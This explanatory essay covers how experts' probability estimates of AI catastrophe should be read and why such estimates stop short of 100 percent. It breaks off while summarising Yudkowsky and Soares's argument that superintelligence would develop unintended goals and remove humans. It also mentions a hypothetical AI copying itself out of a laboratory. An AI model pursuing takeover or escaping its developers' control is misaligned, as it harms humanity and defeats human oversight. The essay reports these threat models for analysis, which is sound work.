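# Why estimates of catastrophe stop short of 100 percent, and how to weigh a 1 percent chance of one

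## What a stated probability of catastrophe says

People who warn about a dangerous technology often attach a percentage to the warning. Nuclear physicists and rocket engineers did so in the twentieth century, and artificial intelligence researchers do so now. In the AI case, the outcome is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's estimate of its probability is informally called p(doom). For years these estimates circulated mostly among specialists. They reached the general news in September 2026, after a run of public warnings from people inside the leading AI companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" foreign to most people.

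A 95 percent estimate of catastrophe allows one chance in twenty of a good outcome. That outcome would surprise whoever made the estimate but wouldn't prove it mistaken, whereas it would disprove a flat prediction that the catastrophe will happen. Someone who gives a 1 percent estimate expects no catastrophe but may still be giving a warning, because the expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, can be large. For example, a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected loss of ten lives. Odds express the same belief as the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 95 percent is 19 to 1 and 1 percent is 1 to 99.

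### Credence and frequency

An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 1 in 400 has counted houses and fires, so the number is a frequency. A disputed letter is either genuine or not, so a historian who is 70 percent sure it is genuine is stating how strongly they believe it given the evidence, rather than a frequency. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence.

The probability of a catastrophe that would end human history can only be a credence (a degree of belief), because there are no past cases to count. Records of smaller failures can inform the number, but someone still has to judge how relevant a few escaped AI agents are to the fate of the species. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said that he has no quantitative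 model and no reference class (a set of comparable past cases) that could show whether the risk is 10 percent or 50, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted the lectures, puts the probability at 10 to 20 percent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

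A person with a credence of 20 percent in some event should still regard staking 20 dollars to win 80 as roughly a fair bet, at least if someone would survive the event to collect, and should never think extinction more likely than "extinction or disempowerment". Over many claims, outsiders can also check a forecaster's calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the share of claims that come true. Claims made at 90 percent should come true nine times in ten. But calibration describes a whole record, so no single outcome settles whether 15 percent was the right number for an AI takeover. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is also only indirect evidence about an event without precedent. Some critics doubt that such numbers mean anything.

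### Event, time span and condition

To compare two figures, a reader needs to know which event each refers to, over what period, and on what condition. Christiano is a useful example because he has given so many. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) took two from one podcast interview. Two more appear in Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and the Toronto lecture added a conditional one. Wilkins's Futurism article, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026), attributes another to him from the same event. The last comes from the podcast host's summary of Christiano's view, as reported in thezvi's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

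| Date | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 10 to 20% | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | none given | none given | Fortune |
| April 2023 | up to about 50% | "doom" | shortly after human-level AI | human-level AI exists | Fortune |
| September 2026 | 4% | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | one year | whatever happens | *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* |
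| September 2026 | 15% | the same | three years | whatever happens | *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* |
| November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | none given | developers take the fastest, easiest route | Christiano and Wiblin |
| November 2026 | "maybe 20 percent" | death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | one year | none given | Wilkins |
| November 2026 | 1 in 3 | superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | one year | no slowing down | thezvi |

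The figures run from 4 to 50 percent, and no two of them need contradict each other.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, leaving anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as one person against the United States military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, but that is not extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might stay alive, even prosperous, with no realistic way to regain influence over the future. Anyone who argues for extinction, rather than disempowerment, has to explain why scattered populations everywhere would fail to survive or adapt. The 1 in 3 is the probability that systems with a certain power will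 exist, whether or not they would use it, so it is not a probability of harm.

The estimates of 4 percent in September and about 20 percent in November, each for a single year, cover different events. The September figure is for irreversible loss of control, while the November figure is for anything arising from misaligned AI that stops a person going about life normally, which would include many recoverable disasters. Part of the increase may still reflect a change of mind. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that over those two months Christiano raised his probability of a sustained acceleration of AI progress from 50 percent to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence. The two figures alone don't show how much of the increase comes from greater alarm and how much from the broader definition.

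The time span of an estimate matters just as much. A constant 4 percent a year would add up to about 11.5 percent over three years, so Christiano's 15 percent implies that the danger grows, averaging about 6 percent in each of the second and third years. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Spread evenly, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year. Hubinger's minimum therefore implies a lower annual risk than Christiano's 4 percent, though of a deadlier event. The article's opening summary replaces "within the next decade" with "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to roughly four and makes the claim much stronger.

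Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies to a world in which developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he said he hoped the true figure was much lower because they will not. His estimate is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, so it is consistent with a lower overall figure. If, for illustration, the coin flip and the 15 percent refer to the same event over the same three years, and developers have a 20 percent chance of taking the fastest path, that path contributes 10 of the 15 percentage points. The other 5 come from the remaining 80 percent of cases, so the risk on slower paths is about 6 percent. As long as the two estimates refer to the same event and period, nobody could consistently hold both and give the fastest path more than a 30 percent chance, because half of anything larger exceeds 15 percent.

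People who repeat a probability tend to leave out its conditions. Wilkins opens by suggesting that the odds of avoiding a "world-ending" takeover "over the next year or so" may be no better than a coin toss. In the transcript, those odds apply only to the fastest path, have no one-year limit, and concern a takeover that some or most people might survive.

### Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, but he dislikes being asked for his p(doom) and has asked people to stop trading such estimates. He objects that the number conveys little about how its holder thinks the world works. As early as 2008 he advised against presenting a judgment reached without numbers as a numerical probability.

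An unconditional figure is the hardest to interpret because it combines a view of the technology with a forecast of politics. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, includes its founder, Joep Meindertsma, in its *List of p(doom) values* at 40 percent, and notes that the remaining 60 percent consists largely of "we can pause". His estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess that governments will act, and his figure for a world without a pause must be a good deal higher. Someone who thinks a pause is impossible and the technical problem only moderately hard might also arrive at 40 percent, but would want quite different policies.

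Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy they think would prevent extinction than for a probability. The answer reveals more about their reasoning. But the question doesn't specify whose policy it means (a treaty, one government's law, a company's rule), and it treats prevention as all or nothing when any real policy leaves some risk. Anyone choosing between safety projects still needs conditional probabilities to judge how much each would reduce the danger, for example if the leading company has years to spare or if rivals are close behind.

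A common compromise is to state two figures, one for superintelligence built soon with today's techniques and one that takes everything into account. This helps, but the first figure may overstate the danger, because if developers do build superintelligence, they will use the techniques available at the time. People will also quote that figure as a forecast, ignoring its condition. Yudkowsky's objection seems more damaging to numbers that people exchange without their conditions than to conditional estimates themselves.

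### How far the estimates spread

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, one of the largest polls on the question, asked AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is a broad event, with no date and no condition. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers and found a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Both are correct summaries, but the mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, which raise the mean without changing the median. PauseAI notes that the survey's medians ranged from 5 to 10 percent depending on the wording of the question.

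The answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them fell between 0 and 70. The 5 percent of the sample at each end is about 66 people. At least 66 or so researchers must therefore have answered zero or something that rounds to it, while at most 66 or so answered above 70 percent, including everyone who answered 100. So near-certainty that AI will not cause such a catastrophe was at least as common in this group as certainty that it will, and probably much more common.

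Forecasters with strong track records have given lower estimates. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, domain experts put existential risk from AI at 3 percent and the risk of an AI catastrophe, a broader category, at 12 percent, according to PauseAI. Kauk describes the gap between such experts and superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy on earlier questions, as roughly an order of magnitude. The superforecasters gave the lower estimates, which puts their figure for existential risk well under 1 percent. Both exercises predate the AI systems and incidents that prompted the warnings of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

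Individuals' estimates cover almost the whole scale. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. Hinton's figures refer to different events and periods. *The Problem*, a briefing on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes him giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him in April 2024 giving more than 50 percent for "the existential threat", which he did not define or date. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that, after Hubinger's statement in September 2026, Hinton said 10 percent for extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. If that is now his own view, he has halved the period over which he gives a 10 percent chance of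 extinction.

People at the low end often decline to give a percentage. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, told interviewers that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. That gives an upper limit only to someone who already has an estimate for nuclear war. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, specifies an event and a rough time span but no probability. He sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity disappears, according to Antena 3, though he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks and the threat from biological weapons.

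These individuals are not a representative sample of the field. Reporters quote striking numbers more readily than dull ones, and speakers may have motives. The L.A. Times mentions cynics who think the big companies stress danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors, and Infobae reports an observation that some safety organizations raise money and that urgency helps them do so. A motive doesn't make an estimate wrong, but it is a reason to give the survey's distribution more weight than famous people's estimates when judging what the field believes.

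Kauk also put the survey's question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He warns that these answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published expert polls.

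## Why estimates stop short of 100 percent

Hardly anyone who warns of catastrophe gives it a probability of exactly 100 percent. Even Yampolskiy stops at 99.99 percent. The usual reason comes from probability theory and has little to do with AI. Statisticians and philosophers have long advised against complete certainty about anything that experience could contradict. Their arguments concern how people learn, how evidence adds up, and what bets a completely certain person would have to accept. Critics have found real exceptions, so it matters whether a forecast of catastrophe is one of them.

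### Learning from evidence

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for changing a credence when new evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, with Cr standing for credence, it reads:

new Cr(H) = Cr(E given H) × Cr(H) ÷ Cr(E)

Cr(H) on the right is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence arrived. Cr(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which combines the case where H is true with the case where it is false:

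Cr(E) = Cr(E given H) × Cr(H) + Cr(E given not-H) × Cr(not-H)

The textbook chapter *Further Constraints on Rational Belief* adds the condition that Cr(E) must be above zero, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

Suppose a forecaster is 99 percent sure that AI will cause a catastrophe. The forecaster then sees evidence that had a 50 percent chance of appearing if no catastrophe is coming, but only a 0.05 percent chance if one is. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's new credence is (0.0005 × 0.99) / (0.0005 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 9 percent.

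Someone who starts at 100 percent has a Cr(not-H) of 0, so the second term of the denominator is 0. The numerator and denominator are then equal, and the credence stays at 1 even if the evidence favors not-H by a billion to one. A prior of 0 can't change either, because it makes the numerator 0 whatever the evidence.

The statistician Dennis Lindley named this advice Cromwell's rule, after a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote in August 1650, shortly before the Battle of Dunbar. In it, Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* reserves a probability of 1 for what logic can prove true and 0 for what logic can prove false. Statistics How To's *Cromwell’s Rule* quotes Lindley's example, the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a little probability, perhaps 1 in a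 million, since otherwise "an army of astronauts returning with samples" would change nothing. If the samples were ten million times likelier on the cheese theory than on any other, they would raise a probability of 1 in a million to about 91 percent but leave a probability of zero unchanged.

Assigning a probability of zero also causes errors in practice. Gene-finding software estimates whether a stretch of DNA belongs to a gene partly from how common its short sequences are in known genes. One such program had to assign a probability to sequences that never appeared in its training data. Two positive values that differed by a factor of a million gave nearly the same results, but with a value of zero the program missed hundreds of genes per genome, because a single unfamiliar sequence ruled out a gene regardless of the other evidence.

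So the number a forecaster leaves for the alternative can be extremely small and still do its job.

### Log odds and infinite evidence

This leaves open whether someone who starts out unsure could gather enough evidence to reach 100 percent. The answer is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. To update odds, a person multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended this scale, called log odds, and measured it in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, and every tenfold increase in the odds adds 10.

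Yudkowsky gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which brings the claim to −20, or about 1 percent. Distances on this scale measure how much evidence someone needs to move from one credence to another. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels, while moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes less than 0.02, although the second step is a change in probability about eleven times as large.

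On the decibel scale for odds, a probability of 1 corresponds to plus infinity and 0 to minus infinity. If a stranger picks a coin at random from two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, the odds that it is the two-headed coin are 1 to 2, or −3 decibels. Each head tossed is twice as likely from that coin as from a fair one, so it adds 3 decibels. Ten heads in a row raise the probability to 99.8 percent, and a thousand would bring it extremely close to 100, but no finite number of heads would reach it. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* states the general result that nobody who starts out less than certain can become certain through finitely many observations of finite strength.

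Becoming certain of one thing requires being certain of something else, even when the coin lands tails. A tail takes the odds of a two-headed coin to zero only if the observer is certain of having seen it and certain that the stranger didn't switch coins between tosses. An observer who allows even a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake or a switch gets a very large but finite amount of evidence.

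Yudkowsky wants to go further and say that 0 and 1 aren't probabilities at all. This conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which gives "A or not A" a probability of 1 and relies on the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to 1. He concedes that mathematicians would have to rederive some familiar theorems. Forecasters don't need this stronger claim. Arbital's version applies only to empirical claims, which include predictions about AI, so forecasters don't have to settle what probability a tautology should have.

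In a companion essay, *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky proposes a test of extreme confidence. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of a statement should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and get about one wrong. He doubts that anyone could do this, even with statements like "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999 percent, the test requires a million statements, which would take about a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. At 99.9999999999 percent, it requires a trillion. Yudkowsky compares that to talking for a hundred human lifetimes, but at the same pace it would take about 950,000 years. Confidence of exactly 100 percent allows no errors in a list of any length.

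People can make a mistake much sooner than that. De Blanc (2008), in a blog post also titled *Infinite Certainty*, shared an online chat in which someone who claimed to be 100 percent sure that 7 is prime agreed to bet on that and on one number after another. The bettor rightly turned down 27, 33, 39 and 49, but then accepted 51, which is 3 times 17, and lost 100 dollars.

Losing on 51 is only weak evidence about 7, because the bettor had grown careless and probably checked 51 less thoroughly than 7. The test therefore depends on which statements count as equally well supported. A forecast of AI catastrophe is most naturally compared with other predictions about what unbuilt technologies will do to the world, and it is hard to imagine anyone making 10,000 of those and getting only one wrong.

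### Staking everything against nothing

Another argument against 100 percent comes from betting. For someone who is 99 percent sure of a claim, risking 99 dollars to win 1 is a fair bet. At 99.99 percent, the fair stake rises to 9,999 dollars. The winnings needed to justify a given stake shrink toward zero as confidence approaches 100 percent, and at 100 percent any stake is fair even with nothing to win.

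The philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1955 that rational people should not be 100 percent certain of anything that could turn out to be false. By his definition, quoted in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), someone who bets with that certainty "can at best lose nothing" and loses something in at least one possible outcome. Rudolf Carnap called the requirement to avoid such bets strict coherence.

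A bet on human extinction can be settled if it pays out only when people survive. Someone completely certain that AI will kill everyone before 2041 should be willing to sign a contract today, for no payment, that hands over everything they own on the first day of that year, since they would lose their property only if they were wrong. Someone who is 99 percent certain should ask for about 1 percent of what the property will be worth. By this test, anyone who calls extinction certain but wouldn't sign is less than certain.

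The argument is weaker than it looks, because signing the contract and refusing it both have an expected value of zero for someone who is completely certain. That person would be indifferent, and could still refuse, reasoning that signing can't help and might hurt.

Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* identifies a different gap. A person's existence isn't a necessary truth, but full credence in it seems harmless because nobody can lose a bet on their own existence. Tang therefore proposes allowing a credence of 1 only when reasoning alone rules out holding that credence and being wrong. "I exist" arguably passes this test. "No asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE" and a prediction of AI catastrophe both fail, because a person could be completely sure of either and be mistaken.

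### Possible events with probability zero

In philosophy, regularity is the thesis that every possibility should receive a credence above zero. Its most general form is probably false.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as possible. No law of pure logic rules out "Clinton is the number 17", yet Hájek thinks it is perfectly rational to give it a credence of 0, as he says in his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*. A more serious difficulty comes from infinity. If an infinitely fine dart is thrown at random at the line between 0 and 1, it is equally likely to hit any point. If each point had the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough points would add up to more than 1. So each point must have probability 0, although the dart is bound to hit one of them.

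Some defenders of regularity, including the philosopher David Lewis, reply that such events have infinitesimal probabilities, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson answered with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Call the probability that every toss lands heads *x*. The first toss lands heads with probability one half, so *x* is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should be *x* too. That gives *x* = *x*/2, which is true only if *x* is zero, even when infinitesimals are allowed.

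Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, calls the argument mistaken. He would keep regularity and give up the assumption that dropping the first toss leaves the probability unchanged. Williamson's defenders reply that the two runs of tosses are physically alike in every way that matters. Even if Howson is right about the coin, regularity has a more general problem. Hájek describes an arms race in which one side adds finer probabilities and the other adds more possibilities. He credits Alexander Pruss with a proof that the second side can always win, because whenever possibilities outnumber the available probability values, some possibility gets probability zero.

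The dart example also offers a reply to the betting argument. A free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½ has an expected value of zero, yet Hájek thinks having the ticket is plainly better than having nothing. By the same reasoning, a person with a credence of 1 has grounds to refuse a bet that they can only lose. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, he also argues that regularity conflicts with the standard Bayesian account of rational action. As Greco (2025) summarizes the problem in *Humility and Complexity*, some coherent hypotheses involve infinite payoffs, and giving each of them a positive probability makes the expected value of every option infinite or undefined.

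These are good objections to regularity as a universal law, but they do little to help a forecaster who wants to say 100 percent. The zeros for the dart and the coin come from dividing the possibilities infinitely finely. The probability that an AI takeover begins at one exact instant may be zero in the same way, but that doesn't make the probability for a whole year zero. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proposition "minuscule" if nobody can rule it out but any positive real probability is clearly too high for it. "There will be no catastrophe this century" covers a huge range of possible histories, and very few people would call it minuscule.

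Greco's own objection, which doesn't depend on infinity, is that people have limited minds and can't hold a probability for every coherent hypothesis. A poker player thinks about the 52 standard cards and gives no probability to an opponent holding the countess of clovers. Adding a catch-all for everything unimagined, at 1 percent for example, doesn't help much, because nobody can say what to expect if the catch-all is true. Greco thinks being open-minded means being ready to replace the whole model when something unexpected happens.

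That seems right about the countess of clovers, but a forecaster can leave room for being wrong without an exotic hypothesis. Even the smallest possible model includes both outcomes, and anyone who has thought about the catastrophe happening has already thought about it not happening.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Ordinary Bayesian updating also creates certainties. The probability of E given E is 1, so a person who learns E and follows Bayes' theorem becomes completely certain of E, and no later evidence can lower that certainty. The observer who saw a tail must remain certain of it, even after noticing that the light was bad.

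Lewis accepted this consequence and applied regularity only to a person's starting credences. Greco finds the restriction hard to justify. People sometimes become certain of things that are false, and someone who does so by this method can't recognize any later evidence of the mistake.

An earlier philosopher, C. I. Lewis, had argued that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. Richard Jeffrey disagreed, joking that "It's probabilities all the way down", and proposed a rule for learning from evidence that is itself uncertain. If an experience changes someone's credence in B without making them sure of it, their new credence in A should be:

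new Cr(A) = Cr(A given B) × new Cr(B) + Cr(A given not-B) × new Cr(not-B)

Suppose a forecaster reads that an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent if the report is accurate and 10 percent if it isn't. If she is 90 percent sure the report is accurate, her estimate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10, or 28 percent. If the laboratory then publishes logs that reduce her confidence in the report to 20 percent, the same formula gives 14 percent. Strict Bayesian updating on the report would have treated it as certain, so her estimate would have been 30 percent and the logs could not have reduced her confidence in the report.

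The rule doesn't determine where the 90 percent comes from, and it assumes that the 30 and the 10 stay fixed while confidence in the report changes. Jaynes dismissed the rule as "ad hockery". Still, it is enough to answer C. I. Lewis, because it describes a way to learn from experience without first becoming certain of anything.

### Certainty that can be given up

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, disagreed with Cromwell's rule more deeply. He held that everyone reasons from a body of claims that they fully believe. They give these claims probability 1 and, for the moment, don't regard error in them as a serious possibility. On Levi's view, a person can be certain of a claim now and still find good reason to give it up later, perhaps because an observation contradicts it or because a rival theory deserves a fair hearing.

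Williamson reaches a similar result by another route. He identifies a person's evidence with what they know and measures every probability relative to that knowledge, so whatever they know has probability 1. If someone watches a red ball and a black ball go into a bag, they know that the bag contains a black ball. But if they then draw a ball and put it back ten thousand times, and get red every time, they no longer know that there is a black ball in the bag, so the probability that there is one falls below 1.

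Both views undercut the argument from learning, which works only if people change their credences solely by Bayes' theorem. Real people don't, so someone can say they are 100 percent sure in May and admit in June that they were wrong.

However, Williamson's view has an awkward consequence for forecasts. *Giving your knowledge half a chance* (2014) considers a person who knows that a thousand fair coins will be flipped tomorrow. The paper argues that, relative to what this person knows, any given coin's probability of landing tails is almost 1 if it will in fact land tails and almost 0 if it will land heads. A forecaster cannot tell which case applies and would do better to say 50 percent.

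Neither Levi nor Williamson offers much support for a 100 percent forecast of catastrophe. Levi's view would require the forecaster to rule out survival as a serious possibility, and Williamson's would require them to know that the catastrophe is coming. Few people who warn about AI claim that much. Many are campaigning for a pause, which would be pointless if no pause could change the outcome.

Levi is also one of the philosophers who, according to Hájek, hold that people can't assign probabilities to their own free choices while still making them. If they are right, a laboratory director deciding whether to go ahead can't treat the disaster as already settled, at least when the decision could prevent it.

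### What the rule means for a forecast of catastrophe

The arguments show only that an empirical forecast about an event that may or may not happen, from someone who could be mistaken about it, should get a credence strictly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that AI will or won't cause an existential catastrophe both fit that description. The researchers in the 2023 survey who answered 0 percent therefore made the same mistake as those who answered 100, unless they were only rounding. Probabilities of 0 and 1 can still be legitimate elsewhere. A tautology can have probability 1, picking an exact point on a line can have probability 0, and perhaps "I exist" and things that a person really knows can have probability 1 as well.

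People often round like this. Hájek opens his slides with a television interview in which the comic character Ali G asks C. Everett Koop, the former surgeon general, how likely he is to die eventually. Koop guarantees it at 100 percent. Nobody would correct him, because the remaining doubt is too small to mention. Billions of past deaths support his figure, while no such record exists for the end of civilization.

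A careful forecaster would stop short of 100 percent even if the catastrophe were already unavoidable, because the rule concerns the forecaster's knowledge. The same rule applies to a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow, so stopping short of 100 percent shows only that the forecaster follows the rule and isn't a special admission that the catastrophe might not happen.

Cromwell's rule excludes an estimate of 100 percent but allows one of 99.9999 percent. So when a forecaster says 95 percent, nearly all of the remaining 5 percentage points reflect real doubt about whether the catastrophe will happen.

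## How 95, 99 and 99.9 percent differ

Estimates of 95, 99 and 99.9 percent are far apart when written as odds, at 19 to 1, 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. Readers tend to take all three as "almost certain" because they are so close together on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Credence | Odds | Chance left over |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
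| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Dividing the odds in one row by the odds in the row above shows how strong the evidence must be to move from one to the other. Moving from 95 to 99 percent takes evidence about 5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent takes evidence about 10 times as likely, and so does moving from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, although these increases are only 0.9 and 0.09 percentage points.

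The difference between 95 and 99 percent matters more for some decisions than for others. A government deciding whether to allow a machine that would probably kill everyone faces almost the same expected loss at either figure, and would presumably refuse both times. Someone planning for survival should care more, because survival is five times as likely at 95 percent as at 99. The difference also matters to anyone judging the forecaster, because a forecaster who says 99 percent is claiming to have much stronger evidence.

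Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent looks close to the 99.999999 percent that TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* reports, but the second figure means odds of 99,999,999 to 1. Moving from the first to the second takes evidence about 10,000 times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong, about as much as moving from 50 percent to 99.99 percent. It is hard to think what that evidence could be, so the extra digits are probably there for emphasis.

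### What it takes to earn a 99

A calibrated forecaster who says 99 percent is wrong about once in a hundred times, but a hundred claims are too few to check this. Someone who is right only 97 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of getting 100 independent claims all correct. For someone who is right exactly 99 percent of the time, the chance of a perfect run falls below 5 percent only at 299 claims, so it takes about that many, all correct, to show that a forecaster does better than 99 percent. By the same standard, showing that a forecaster does better than 95 percent takes 59 claims, and better than 99.9 percent takes almost 3,000.

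The claims also have to be independent. Three hundred forecasts that all depend on who wins one election count more like one forecast than 300.

Nobody can build a track record from forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make another forecast after the first correct one. A forecaster who puts extinction at 99 percent therefore has to rely on a record from other subjects, and people's records at that level of confidence are often poor.

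In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on how often people are right when they feel virtually certain. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right about 73 percent of the time instead of 99. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time, so their odds should have been between 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

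Participants were still overconfident when the researchers first gave them a lecture on odds and probabilities, which suggests that misunderstanding large odds doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. When the researchers offered bets on answers that participants had rated at 50 to 1 or better, most participants accepted terms that would have lost them money.

No one could use these results to correct a forecast about AI. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about three quarters right, and underconfident on easier sets. Later critics argued that most of this contrast comes from the researchers' methods. Practice also reduces overconfidence. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters, all of whom regularly find out whether they were right, show little or none.

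Political forecasters fall in between. The Good Judgment Project, a research program led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, followed thousands of volunteers who forecast hundreds of world events over three years in the 2010s. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and the gap was most noticeable in their most confident forecasts. A 3-point gap hardly matters at 60 percent, but at 99 percent it means being right 96 times in 100, so errors are four times as common as the forecaster claims.

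Those volunteers had training, teammates and questions that resolved within months. People who forecast the effects of superintelligence have had no such feedback on those forecasts, so they are more like the participants of 1977 than the weather forecasters.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a forecaster gave an event a 95 percent chance and it didn't happen, they had given the actual outcome 5 percent, so the penalty is −ln(0.05), or about 3. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the same failed forecast, the penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90.

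| Forecast that turns out wrong | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.903 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they really believe, but the rules differ in how much they penalize exaggeration. Someone who believes 95 percent but says 100 raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.0475 to 0.05, a difference most people wouldn't notice over a career. Under the logarithmic rule, the same exaggeration makes the expected penalty infinite.

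Under the logarithmic rule, raising a forecast from 95 to 99 percent reduces the penalty by about 0.04 if the event happens and increases it by 1.61 if it doesn't. The change lowers the expected penalty only for someone who is more than about 97.5 percent sure the event will happen.

Forecasting tournaments have a practical reason to prefer the Brier score, because under the logarithmic rule one wrong forecast of 100 percent would permanently ruin a forecaster's record. But the logarithmic rule seems better for judging extreme claims, because the Brier score barely distinguishes a failed forecast of 99 percent from one of 99.9999 percent, even though the second forecaster claimed evidence about 10,000 times as strong.

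### The case for near-certain extinction

The best-known argument for an estimate near 100 percent is Yudkowsky's case against building superintelligence with present methods, which he and Nate Soares set out in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their reasoning starts from training. Developers reward an AI system for its behavior and cannot directly choose its goals. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may want red barns, but it may also like bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Because many motives would produce the same red barn, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system to end up with a jumble of them. While the system is weak, nobody can tell which motives it has. Once it becomes much more capable, it can find ways to satisfy them that no longer involve doing what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which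 selected humans for having children and produced a species that invented contraception.

For almost any such set of goals, they continue, people are in the way or using resources the system could use. A superhuman system would have many ways to remove them. Soares has listed hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and physical effects not yet discovered, and thinks these are easily enough. He adds that people have to do something delicate and precise to make the world safe, while an AI that doesn't care about them can choose from many destructive actions.

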